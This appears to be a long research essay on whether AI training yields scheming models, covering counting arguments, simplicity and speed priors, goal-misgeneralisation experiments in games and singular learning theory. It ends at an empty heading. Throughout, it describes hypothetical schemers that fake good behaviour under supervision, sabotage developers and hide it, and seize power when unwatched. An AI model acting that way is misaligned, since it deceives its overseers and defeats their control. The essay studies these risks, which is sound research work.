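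- Pick both ends of the chord at random on the circle, and turn the triangle so that one corner sits at one end. The chord is longer than a side if its other end falls between the other two corners, which happens on a third of the circle. The probability is 1/3.
- Pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles. The triangle's sides lie half a radius from the centre, so the chord is longer if the point falls on the inner half. The probability is 1/2.
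- Pick a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint. The chord is longer if this point lies within half a radius of the centre, and that smaller disc has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

Each method spreads probability evenly over something, and the word "random" does not determine which method to use. A theorist must likewise choose whether to spread probability evenly over functions, parameter settings or goals. Goals are especially awkward because they have no natural unit. For example, "make paperclips" and "make steel paperclips" could count as one goal or two.

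Belrose and Pope add that coins and dice obey the principle only because people make them that way. Even a die does not land in every orientation equally often, since it almost never balances on a corner. They conclude that the principle is false and that every counting argument fails at its first step.

Carlsmith objects that Belrose and Pope offer nothing in place of the principle of indifference. If we know only that one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer, most of us would give a particular stranger there about a one in 1,000 chance of being the murderer, though nobody designed the town as a lottery. This is a reasonable complaint about Belrose and Pope's philosophy of probability, but it does little for the counting argument. A town is already divided into people, whereas we would have to choose how to divide up the possible outcomes of training. We can do better than that for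 networks, because developers produce networks by a known procedure that researchers can study.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger agreed that counting functions does not work, but replied that his own arguments counted parameter settings, or the bit strings that specify programs. Counting this way leads to the opposite prediction, that networks will not overfit, because the few simple functions each have a great many parameter settings. The Oxford group found this pattern in random networks.

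Alignment researcher Steven Byrnes called the counting argument and the simplicity argument "two sides of the same coin" in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay. A short specification leaves some bits unused, and those bits can take any value, which means that many different bit strings encode the same specification.

Suppose every program is a string of 20 bits and all strings are equally likely. If the intended goal takes 6 bits to specify, the other 14 can take any value, so 2¹⁴ = 16,384 strings produce that goal. A schemer goal that takes 18 bits leaves 2 bits free, so only 4 strings produce it. The total number of strings that produce schemer goals then depends on how many such goals there are.

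| Length of intended goal | Schemer goals | Copies of intended goal | Copies of all schemer goals | Chance of a schemer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | 1,000 of 18 bits | 16,384 | 4,000 | 20% |
| 6 bits | 5,000 of 18 bits | 16,384 | 20,000 | 55% |
| 8 bits | 1,000 of 18 bits | 4,096 | 4,000 | 49% |
| 6 bits | 1,000 of 15 bits | 16,384 | 32,000 | 66% |
| 6 bits | 1 of 4 bits | 16,384 | 65,536 | 80% |

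The last row is closest to Hubinger's view, in which the simplest long-term goal is shorter than the intended one. Small changes in the lengths or the numbers reverse the result, and nobody has measured either for a real network. Hubinger accepts that we do not understand the parameter space well enough to do the count effectively.

The corrected count also explains why the addition networks generalised. A program that memorised the 992 training answers and output zero everywhere else would have to store about 14,200 bits, because each answer is one of 19,999 possible sums and takes about 14.3 bits. A general rule for addition is far shorter in any ordinary programming language, so it has vastly more copies.

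This refutes another of Belrose and Pope's parodies. They argue that overfitting should count as simple, because an overfitting network can compute a constant function outside the training set. The constant is simple, but the network must also fit the training data and then switch to the constant, which makes the whole function long. Carlsmith makes the same objection without the numbers.

A schemer, however, does not need to store the training answers. It works them out as an honest model does, because giving the right answers serves its goal. Every extra training problem adds another 14.3 bits to the memorising program but does not make the schemer any longer. So a counting argument can correctly predict that networks generalise on addition without ruling out scheming by a model that is capable of it. Byrnes's argument explicitly assumes a powerful AI system that can already plan far ahead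 and deceive people, so the small networks that have supplied much of the evidence on generalisation are not good test cases.

In the same discussion, another commenter asked what counting still adds once we weight every goal by its simplicity. Most lottery tickets lose, and we can infer that a particular ticket will probably lose only because all tickets have the same chance. That seems right to me. A weighted count is an ordinary probability calculation, and its result depends on where the weights come from.

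### How much a simpler goal saves

Carlsmith tries to estimate how much simpler a schemer's goal could be. He considers measuring simplicity by the length of the code a programmer would need to reproduce the network's algorithm, or by the number of parameters the network uses for it. He prefers the parameter count because parameters are a resource the network actually has to divide among its tasks.

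He starts with a model of a trillion parameters and assumes that at most 1% of them represent concepts as complex as honesty. If the model has at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes at most a million parameters, or a millionth of the total. But a schemer can't save that much, because it also needs the concept of honesty in order to fake it. It can only save parameters on the connection between a concept and the model's motives. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, it can number each one with 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, choosing the simplest schemer goal over a goal of average length would save about 50 parameters, or one part in twenty billion.

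Carlsmith concludes that the advantage is probably very small, but this depends on why simplicity matters. If it matters because spare parameters help the model with its other tasks, then saving 50 parameters is negligible. If training instead selects programs in proportion to their number of copies, saving 50 bits multiplies the odds by 2⁵⁰, about a quadrillion. In the example with 20-bit strings, a difference of just 12 bits multiplied the odds by 4,096. Carlsmith finds the first explanation more compelling but reads Hubinger as assuming something like the second, so the two could agree on the length of every program and still disagree greatly about the size of the advantage.

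The simplicity argument predicts which goals schemers would have. If training strongly prefers the simplest long-term goal, and that goal happens to be "maximise hydrogen", then a model trained entirely to collect gold coins should end up trying to maximise hydrogen. Carlsmith doubts this, and in most stories about scheming, the model's goal has some connection with its training. One could reply that concepts prominent in training are easier to turn into goals. But the intended goal and the reward are especially prominent in training, so this would make non-schemer goals simpler too.

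### Short programs and fast programs

A short program can take a long time to run. A few lines of code can find the ten-millionth prime by testing one number after another, while a stored table of primes takes much more space but gives the answer almost at once. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, favours short programs however long they run. A speed prior penalises running time as well as length.

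The distinction matters because a schemer's algorithm may be short to write down but slow to run. It has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal and keep checking whether to stop behaving well. Checking could take a lot of computation if the developers set traps. Carlsmith compares it to planning a crime in a police state where officers constantly tempt people to break the law and control much of the information people can get. A schemer that sabotages its developers' work also has to hide the sabotage.

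To weigh the extra reasoning against the simpler goal, Carlsmith imagines a network that performs 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If it needs ten steps to decide to play along, it spends 0.1% of its computation on that decision. That share is a thousand times the one-millionth of parameters that he allows for representing a concept like honesty. He therefore guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of the simpler goal. But he has no way to convert between parameters and computing steps, which the comparison requires. He also notes that a model might do the reasoning in parallel with useful work, or remember its conclusion instead of working it out each time. Byrnes accepts that speed counts against scheming, but suspects that the effect may be tiny.

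Carlsmith has another reason to think that schemers might perform worse. He compares two equally clever people who spend a million years stacking bricks, one because he loves it and the other because he will eventually get a large sum of money to spend on making paperclips. The one who loves it would probably stack better, and a model whose habits and tastes concern the task itself might similarly outperform a schemer. But Carlsmith also says that people often do excellent work for purely instrumental reasons.

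Hubinger agrees that schemers are slower, but doubts that this will help. He cites an experiment that trained language models of different sizes to translate. Models just large enough to fit the training data had the worst test loss, and larger ones did better. He takes this to mean that a strong preference for fast programs would ruin generalisation, so developers will move away from it. The experiment is weaker evidence than he suggests, because a network with fewer parameters both does less computation and takes less space to write down, so the experiment does not separate speed from length very well. Developers also might not need a strong preference, since a mild one could be enough if Carlsmith is right about the relative costs.

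### Goals as parts and goals as summaries

Belrose and Pope also consider a way to save the counting argument. The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests that we apply the principle of indifference only to variables that explain the others. If a network had a separate slot for its goal, and whatever was in the slot explained its behaviour, we could spread probability evenly over goals but not over behaviours. The argument about schemers would then survive, but the parody about overfitting would fail because it counts behaviours.

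Belrose and Pope use the term "goal realism" for the view that goals come first in this way. They hold the opposing view, goal reductionism, which says that a network learns many habits triggered by different situations, and that a goal is a summary an observer may find useful. They argue that a general-purpose planner with an exchangeable goal would be wasteful because it would have to keep information that might be relevant to some other goal but not to its own. Training a whole network for its task usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts.

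They also doubt that an explicit objective inside a system would determine what the system does. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes operation plans, a classifier estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice suit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest score. Even with a huge number of proposals, the system would find plans that exploit quirks of the classifier, perhaps telling the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, rather than a plan to blackmail the hospital's administrators into cancelling all future surgery. The example shows that an "objective" in the code need not act like a person's desire. But the worry about scheming concerns systems that understand the wider world, and this classifier learned from past medical plans and has no such understanding.

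The two views support different predictions about the delivery robot. If the robot has a slot that contains "red door", we can expect it to plan routes to the red door that it never took in training, and perhaps to remove obstacles that it has never seen. If it has only a collection of habits, we should expect it to do what it did in similar situations. Belrose and Pope say that reductionism makes goals easy to predict, because a system trained to reproduce goal-directed behaviour will show a similar goal. They concede that it is still an open question which of several learned patterns will prevail in unfamiliar situations, such as the second building. Goal realism does not answer that question either, because we could know that the robot has a slot without knowing what the slot contains.

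Carlsmith answers that explicit goals obviously explain some behaviour. He buys a flight to New York, for example, because he wants to go there and knows that the flight will get him there. If AI systems plan in this way, they have goals in a sense that matters, however philosophers define the word. He accepts that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if models had goals only in a very thin sense. One of the essay's two authors later explained that they had not meant to deny that some AI systems will be well described as having goals, and attacked goal realism only to block a fallback for the principle of indifference. So this dispute matters less than its length in the essay suggests. A system that behaves well under supervision and seizes power without it is a schemer for practical purposes, whether or not it has a goal slot.

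### Do known biases count against scheming?

Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their objections to the counting argument cannot justify such a low figure, because refuting an argument for scheming only restores the probability we would have assigned without it. Someone who starts from Carlsmith's 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, would need evidence that favours "no scheming" by a factor of 333 to reach 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, since Carlsmith's applies only to capable, goal-directed models that understand their situation. Still, Belrose and Pope need positive evidence against scheming, and they briefly offer some.

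One argument against scheming is that modern deep networks behave like ensembles of shallower ones, and a shallow network would struggle with the chains of if-then reasoning that scheming requires. This may limit what a model can do in a single pass through the network, but a language model can write down intermediate steps and read them back, which gives it as many passes as it needs. The argument also applies to honest planning. If a model can work through a long engineering problem, it is hard to see why it couldn't manage ten steps of reasoning about its own training.

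They also cite a bias towards low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little. A schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it could now escape. This argument is more interesting because it uses a specific inductive bias to reach a conclusion about a goal. But it is hard to decide what counts as a small change. Adding "not" to an instruction is a one-word change, and a useful assistant has to do something completely different in response. Networks evidently learn such distinctions when training rewards them. Training would not directly reward the switch to seizing power, so the bias may have more influence there. However, a schemer need not learn the switch as a separate habit if it follows from planning that the model already does. Nobody in this debate has tested whether the bias makes such plans less likely.

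Their remaining comparison is with the brain. They say that the part of the cortex that handles language does not pretend to model language in pursuit of a hidden objective. This is another biological analogy, even though they want to replace analogies with the study of training. It also considers only one part of the brain, and whole humans scheme fairly often.

Together, these considerations might justify an estimate somewhat lower than the hazy argument suggests, but nowhere near 333 times lower. Carlsmith said he would find evidence about SGD's actual biases much more interesting than the dispute over indifference, and that good evidence could quickly override any count.

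### Where the argument stands in 2026

Some critics now direct the objection at the broader claim that AI systems will almost certainly have goals hostile to humans. Yudkowsky and Soares call it "vanishingly unlikely" that an AI's preferences would match ours, which Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, reads as a claim about the relative sizes of two spaces. Gyges compares the broader claim to the creationist argument that working proteins are too rare among possible proteins to have arisen by chance. Evolution modifies proteins that already work instead of drawing them at random, and the human proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% alike. AI developers similarly start from existing systems and from data that humans produced.

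The comparison works against anyone who imagines drawing a mind at random from all possible minds. It is weaker against Carlsmith, who grants that training will produce a model that performs well and asks which of those models it will be. Gyges does not claim that AI is inherently safe, and accepts that careless developers could still cause a disaster.

A forum discussion in May 2026 covered much of the same ground, starting from Bertrand's paradox. A defender of counting argued that training draws from a particular distribution, even if we do not know which, and that friendly goals take up a tiny share of almost any distribution unless someone builds in very specific information. The critic replied that, of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps very few would produce one with legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. We do not know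 how hard it is to set up a training process that produces harmless goals just as reliably.

By then the two sides disagreed less than you would think from their slogans. The critic accepted that counting arguments provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how developers actually train these systems. The defender gave some purely illustrative numbers. A random network that happened to be superintelligent might have a 1 in 10^9,999 chance of being friendly. Starting from a network pretrained on human text might raise this to about 20%, and further training might raise it to about 50%.

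## Agents that learned a different goal from the intended one

To find out which goal an agent has learned, researchers need to test it where the candidate goals would lead it to different places, as the second building did for the delivery robot. The best-known tests use small video games, where an agent can play thousands of levels and anyone can see where it goes.

### The coin at the end of the level

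*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game for measuring how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The character starts at the far left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets its only reward by collecting a coin at the far right. Since the coin is always there, an agent earns the same reward whether its goal is to get the coin or to reach the end of the level.

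In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then moved the coin to random places within reach. The agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Judging by the scores, the failure was less complete than this sounds. Langosco's group plotted its rates without printing the numbers, but *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and reports that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. Most of that was probably luck, because the coin often lies in the path of an agent that is heading right. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50% of levels, and the standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive. The standard agent missed the coin in about 41% of levels and probably reached the end in only some of those, since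 agents sometimes die or get stuck.

So a success rate reveals little about a goal without a baseline. Langosco's group also gives a formal test of whether an agent's path is more probable if the agent is heading for some goal or if it is following a fixed rule that reacts to whatever is in front of it. On artificial paths in a grid, the test gave a path to the goal's old location a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, and mostly random wandering about 0.07. Goal misgeneralisation also requires a low reward in the new environment, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition never specifies what counts as low. It is unclear whether 59% of the coins would qualify.

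Small changes to the training levels reduced the problem. When Langosco's group placed the coin at random in just 2% of the levels, the agents went for it far more often, and raising that percentage helped further. Some critics of counting arguments cite this result against them, because many stranger rules would also have fitted the mixed levels. Shah and colleagues instead spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level. Their agent then collected coins anywhere in the level, although it had never seen one in the other 80% during training.

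"Go to the end" could mean reaching the wall that ended every level or continuing in the same direction. Langosco's group made the wall permeable, and the agent carried on through it all 114 times it got there. The training method also produces a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to them. The critic and the part that chooses actions share their image-processing layers and learned from the same levels, but they came to rely on different features.

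Langosco's group found similar failures in three other games.

| Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line | Yellow gem and red diagonal line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

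In the third game, the agent sometimes even got distracted by the pictures of keys in its inventory, shown in a corner of the screen.

### Did simplicity predict "go right"?

Langosco's group expected agents to learn a proxy, meaning a goal that correlates with the intended one in training, when the proxy is easier to learn. A proxy might be easier to learn because it uses simpler features or provides feedback more often. The expectation is sensible, but the group measured neither property. It also designed the games to produce goal misgeneralisation, and other researchers had already proposed the ideas for two of them. The results confirm that the failure can happen, but they don't show that anyone predicted the goal "go right" from a measure of simplicity.

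There are at least four measures that someone could have tried.

| Measure | What it favours in CoinRun | Available before training? |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | "Go right", if "right" is a basic word of the language | Yes, once someone has fixed the language |
| Ease of detecting the feature | Unclear | Yes, by training a small classifier on screenshots |
| Frequency of feedback | "Go right", which makes progress at almost every step | Yes, by counting |
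| How early the network learns it | Unknown | Only from trial runs |

Description length seems to predict the learned goal well here because the game has a button for "right". A program that keeps pressing it doesn't need to describe a coin or work out how to reach one. But in a language with a word for "coin", the descriptions of "go right" and "reach the coin" would be about equally long.

Ease of detection predicts the wrong goal in the maze. The cheese is a different colour from everything else, so a network should find it easily. The position of the top right square changes with the size of the maze, and Peli Grietzer, who later analysed one of the maze agents, notes that identifying it takes sophisticated computation over the whole maze. The agents trained with the cheese in a fixed place still went to the corner. Calling "go up and right" the simpler goal because it requires no detection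 would mean switching the measure of simplicity to description length after seeing the result.

Langosco suggests that the agent pursued keys because of how frequently they provided feedback. Counting the rewards gives this explanation only weak support. In a training level with five keys and ten chests, a perfect agent collects five keys and opens five chests, so either goal would be rewarded five times. The agent does collect a key before it opens a chest, which may have helped it learn to pursue keys.

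How early a network learns a feature seems the most promising of the four, though it requires some training. Before the main run, a developer could train some small networks on levels where only the coin predicts reward and others on levels where only position does, then compare how fast the two groups learn. None of these studies did this. The test would be worth trying on colour and shape, where existing results conflict. A forecast based on networks finding colour simpler would have been right for Langosco's agent, which followed colour, but wrong for Brown and Young's experiments, where shape tended to outweigh colour.

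### A mouse with more than one aim

It is too simple to say that the agent learned to go to the corner, at least for a version trained with cheese that moved around a little. Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco's agents, a network with 3.5 million parameters that controls a mouse, in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. The mouse always started at the bottom left, and during training the cheese appeared at random within the 5×5 region at the top right. In the largest mazes (25×25), that region is 4% of the area.

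Turner's group then placed the cheese anywhere in the maze. They focused on mazes with a "decision square", where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the top right corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 69.1% of these mazes, but it sometimes came within a few squares of the cheese and went on to the corner.

Four distances predicted the outcome in 83.3% of the mazes held back for testing. Grietzer repeated the analysis on 5,239 mazes with a decision square and found that three distances were enough for 82.4%, when always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese if:

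- the cheese was close to the top right corner in a straight line;
- the walk from the decision square to the cheese was short;
- the cheese was close to the decision square in a straight line (the evidence for this is weak).

The last two distances are hard to separate because their correlation is 0.89. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving out the straight-line distance did not reduce accuracy. Grietzer also concluded that the fourth distance in the original analysis, from the decision square to the corner, was a statistical artefact.

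The effect of the corner is much better established. The mouse made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner in one maze, but refused a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner in another. An agent with fixed desires for cheese and the corner, and some impatience, should care only about the number of steps. Turner's group instead describes the mouse using shard theory, the view that an agent consists of several drives, or shards, which different situations activate to different degrees. On this account, the drive towards cheese is strongest in situations like those in which it earned reward.

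This fits the data well, but a cleverly chosen single goal could too. Grietzer suggests one in which the mouse gains value on every turn from being near the corner, gets a fixed bonus for cheese, and doesn't know that eating the cheese ends the game. He doubts it would survive a proper test, though he had not run one. One reader worried that this network is too weak for us to learn much from it about smarter agents, and predicted that "it wants cheese" would become the more accurate description as agents got better at the task.

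### Changing what the mouse pursues

Turner's group also changed the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes from each image. They recorded 32,768 of these numbers about halfway through the network, once with the cheese in view and once without, and called the difference the cheese vector. When they subtracted this vector from the activations at every step, without retraining the network, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese and headed for the top right.

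Subtracting the cheese vector may have hidden the cheese from the network without changing any desire for it. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was in the same place or nearby, as we would expect if subtracting it meant "no cheese here". But the altered network sometimes behaved differently from the unaltered one in a maze without cheese, so this can't be the full explanation.

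They had more control with 128 grids of numbers, called channels, at the same point in the network. Eleven of the channels visibly tracked the cheese. In channel 55, for example, the numbers were positive where the cheese was and negative elsewhere. Setting a single number in that channel to a large positive value often drew the mouse to the matching place in the maze. This worked reliably for places towards the upper right and less well elsewhere.

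A reader asked why this counted as a motivation, when channel 55 might only encode where the cheese is. Turner replied that any motivation must eventually reduce to parts that don't look like motivations. That seems right, but the reader's distinction matters for predicting goals, because a network can register an object without pursuing it. In the later paper version, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), the researchers replaced the cheese-tracking numbers with those from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, but in most cases the mouse still went to the top right. *Exploring shard-like behavior* similarly found that every layer of the network encodes the presence of cheese, but that cheese affects behaviour only in parts of the maze. So even a perfect measure of how easily a network detects cheese would not have predicted when the mouse would go for it.

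### How the forecasters did

This study is unusual because people forecast a goal before they saw the results. Turner, posting as TurnTrout, published a questionnaire in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* and asked readers to post their answers. His team had already finished the first round of experiments, and at least one reader had discussed the results with them. The team had also recorded its own predictions along the way and promised to review them later.

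Most of the readers who described the mouse's behaviour correctly expected it to head for the top right by default and to go for the cheese when it was close enough. They were less accurate about the details. One expected the cheese's influence to drop sharply with distance, perhaps to nothing beyond five squares, but Grietzer found a smooth decline. The same reader thought that straight-line distance would matter and walking distance would not, but the statistics support roughly the reverse.

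Another reader estimated the probability that each distance would matter after controlling for the others. We can score six of these estimates using Grietzer's analysis, if we count the weak result as a yes.

| Being closer makes the mouse more likely to take the cheese | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner, straight line | 90% | Yes |
| Cheese to corner, walking | 92% | No |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 70% | Weakly yes |
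| Decision square to cheese, walking | 73% | Yes |
| Decision square to corner, straight line | 35% | No |
| Decision square to corner, walking | 32% | No |

The average squared error is 0.21, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% to everything. About two thirds of the error comes from the second row, and without it the average would be 0.08. That row is the hardest to score, because walking distance to the corner predicts the mouse's choices on its own, and its effect changes sign only when the other distances are included. The forecast was decent, but it came from only one person.

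The questionnaire also asked whether the network would have a single objective that it plans over. Four readers gave clear probabilities: 0.5%, 10%, 10% and 80%. Turner's group concluded that the network had no single goal, which supports the three low estimates, although the group was judging its own theory.

Readers seem to have underestimated how easily the mouse could be steered. Five of them estimated a 1% to 40% chance that editing at most 0.01% of the activations would send the mouse to a range of places in at least three quarters of mazes. Changing one activation out of 32,768, well below 0.01%, often worked. But Turner's group did not measure how often, so it is unknown whether the edit worked in three quarters of mazes.

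These forecasters relied on what they knew about image-processing networks and where the mouse had received its rewards. None of them calculated the simplicity of "cheese" or "corner". Their partial success suggests that people who understand the training set-up can predict a goal reasonably well, even without a general theory of inductive bias.

### How much contrary evidence a proxy survives

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) measures how many "distinguishing" levels it takes to stop an agent from learning the wrong goal. A level is distinguishing if an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still do badly on the true goal.

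Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and 1% of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 point in each of those levels and nothing in the rest, so its average is at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training stops within 0.01 of the best average, it may produce this agent. The agent can then fail almost completely if it is later given only distinguishing levels.

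The proposed remedy uses regret, the difference between the best possible score in a level and the agent's score. An adversary keeps choosing the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary will keep choosing mazes with the cheese away from the corner. An ideal agent that can see the whole level has zero regret on every level, so if training brings the worst-case regret within 0.01 of that minimum, the agent's average score over any mix of the available levels is at most 0.01 below the best possible.

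The proof concerns ideal training, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested real methods in three grid games. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%.

With ordinary training, agents in the game with cheese in the corner and in a version of the keys and chests game learned the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In a third game, where the cheese normally sat on a dish and the proxy was to reach the dish, about 1% was enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that their theory does not model inductive bias, and it does not obviously explain the tenfold gap. The gap may therefore reflect an inductive bias towards locations, although the games may also differ in how much the wrong goal reduces reward in each distinguishing level.

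This is a useful way to measure the strength of a proxy because it gives a number, not just "learned" or "not learned". But getting the number requires training the agents, so it can help forecast the goals of later agents only if it is similar across games and networks. In CoinRun, 2% was enough to overcome "go right", although that was a different game with different graphics.

The adversary usually helped. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, every version of the regret method prevented the failure when 1% of the levels distinguished the intended goal from the unintended one. The strongest version worked in all three games at every tested share of such levels above zero. It relied on a separate program to calculate the best possible score for each level, which developers usually don't have. When the same method had to estimate that score from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than ordinary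 training in the keys and chests game.

The method also needs a source of revealing levels and a correct reward in each of them. An adversary that can only replay old levels will fail if the training set contains no revealing ones. An adversary that edits levels can still succeed if its edits can move the cheese away from the corner. For the delivery robot, this would mean that the developer doesn't have to know in advance that the robot might learn "nearest door" as its goal, but does have to let the adversary move the doors.

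### Language-model agents and useless keys

All of these agents learned their games from scratch. Language-model agents usually receive their goal in a written prompt, after training on a huge amount of text. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested one in grid worlds that resemble the keys and chests game. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. But an object that looked like a goal still systematically influenced its behaviour in grids where that object served no purpose.

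The study suggests that the agent had learned to associate keys with progress in games and did not always suppress the association when the prompt gave it another goal. This resembles Langosco's agent, which went on collecting keys it could not use, but the likely cause is different. Langosco's agent was trained with rewards in a game where keys were scarce, so a researcher could look at those levels and guess that keys would become a proxy. If the study's suggestion is right, a similar guess about the language model would require knowing which associations it had learned from its training text, well before it was placed in the grid.

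## Singular learning theory and the choice between solutions

Nobody could tell in advance whether "go right" was simpler than "get the coin", because there were several measures of simplicity and no theory to determine which one matters in training. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, proposes a measure. It is the most developed mathematical theory of the volume of parameter space near a solution. Classical statistics mostly assumes that exactly one setting of the parameters produces each function. A model is singular if it violates this assumption. Neural networks are singular because many settings compute the same function.

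### Free energy

The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which keeps a probability distribution over all parameter settings instead of choosing one network. It starts with a distribution called the prior and gives more weight to settings that make the training data more probable, which produces the posterior.

Let L be the average, over n training examples, of −log of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. Then e^(−nL) is the probability it gave to all n right answers together. For example, if it gave a probability of 1/2 to each of three right answers, L is 0.693 and e^(−3 × 0.693) = 1/8. The posterior probability of a region of parameter space is the sum of e^(−nL) over all settings in the region, weighted by the prior, divided by the same sum for the whole space. The free energy F of a region is −log of its sum. A region with free energy lower by 1 than another's therefore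 has about 2.7 times as much posterior probability, and one with free energy lower by 10 has about 22,000 times as much.

Watanabe proved that for large n, under certain technical conditions,

F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is now the loss at the best solution in the region and λ is the learning coefficient. The formula has a simple explanation. With n examples, a setting keeps most of its weight only if its loss is within about 1/n of the best, and the volume of such settings shrinks roughly as (1/n)^λ. The sum is then about e^(−nL) × n^(−λ), and −log of that is nL + λ log n.

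### A round bowl and a flat valley

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapts λ to the neighbourhood of a single trained network. It defines λ by how fast the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε goes to zero. In the simplest cases, this volume is proportional to ε^λ.

In a network with two parameters, a loss of w₁² + w₂² forms a round bowl, and the settings with a loss below ε fill a disc with area πε. If the loss is just w₁², the second parameter has no effect and the loss forms a flat valley. In a valley of length 2, the settings with a loss below ε fill a strip with area 4√ε. Making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's by only 10. The exponent of ε in each area is λ, which is 1 for the bowl and 1/2 for the valley.

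| Loss | Shape | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | round bowl | 1 |
| 100w₁² + 100w₂² | steeper bowl | 1 |
| w₁² | flat valley | 1/2 |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | bowl with a flatter bottom | 1/2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | two valleys that cross | 1/4 |

λ is something like a count of the parameters that matter. It does not measure curvature, since the steeper bowl has the same λ despite having a hundredth of the area at every ε. An ordinary bowl in d dimensions has λ = d/2, and each unused parameter lowers λ by 1/2. For example, if a robot's network ignores redness, the parameters that would have detected redness can vary freely, which lowers λ. The theory calls a solution with a lower λ simpler in this sense.

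The delivery robot with two weights shows that λ does not always distinguish between solutions that fit equally well. Its loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², so the settings that fit lie along a straight line, and λ is 1/2 at every point on it. The formula therefore gives "red door" and "nearest door" the same free energy, and the choice between them depends on terms it omits, such as the prior.

### Trading accuracy for simplicity

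Suppose one solution is simpler than another, with λ lower by 10, but less accurate, with a loss higher by 0.001. The simpler solution's penalty for loss is larger by 0.001 × n, and the more accurate solution's penalty for complexity is larger by 10 × log n.

| Examples (n) | Penalty for higher loss | Penalty for higher λ | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 69 | simpler |
| 100,000 | 100 | 115 | simpler |
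| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 138 | more accurate |

The two penalties are equal at about 117,000 examples, and the favoured solution switches abruptly around that point. The formula favours the simpler solution by about 440 to 1 at 110,000 examples and the other by about 2,100 to 1 at 125,000. Researchers call such a switch a phase transition. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) starts from description length instead of volume and also concludes that the features a learner prefers depend on how much training data it has.

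If two goals have exactly the same training loss, the first penalty is zero at every n and only λ separates them. If their λ values differ by 10, the simpler goal is favoured by a factor of n¹⁰, which is 10³⁰ at a thousand examples and 10⁶⁰ at a million. If they differ by 0.1, the factor rises only from about 2 to about 4. In both cases, more data of the same kind strengthens the preference. If "nearest door" has the lower λ in the robot's first building, a Bayesian learner will become more confident in it with every further run there.

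Different data can reverse this. If a few runs with a distant red door raise the loss of "nearest door" by 0.001, we get the case in the table, and "red door" becomes the preferred solution after about 117,000 runs. New kinds of data can also change λ, because λ depends on which parameters matter for the data.

### Measuring λ near a trained network

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network. Lau and colleagues estimate it with a random walk that starts at the trained parameters:

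1. Move a little down the slope of the loss on a random batch, as SGD would.
2. Move a little back towards the trained parameters, so that the walk stays nearby.
3. Add random noise to every parameter, record the loss, and repeat.
4. Subtract the loss at the trained parameters from the average loss along the walk, and multiply the difference by nβ.

The number β sets how strongly the loss restrains the noise, and its usual value is 1/log n. Suppose there is one parameter and nβ is 50. If the loss is w², the average loss along the walk settles at about 0.01, which gives λ = 0.5. If the loss is w⁴, the average is about 0.005 and λ is 0.25. Changing an unused parameter never raises the loss, so that parameter adds nothing to λ.

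Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on networks without nonlinear functions, whose true λ is known, and found it accurate up to 100 million parameters. No such check exists for other networks. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that the estimator's random walk is not guaranteed to converge, but its own exact method only handles polynomials in two variables. The walk can also move to a better solution, and then the estimate no longer describes the original network. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) reports walks that dropped into a different state with a lower loss, and its step sizes were chosen by hand to avoid this. Comparisons between networks measured in the same way are therefore more reliable than the absolute numbers.

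### Stages in two small transformers

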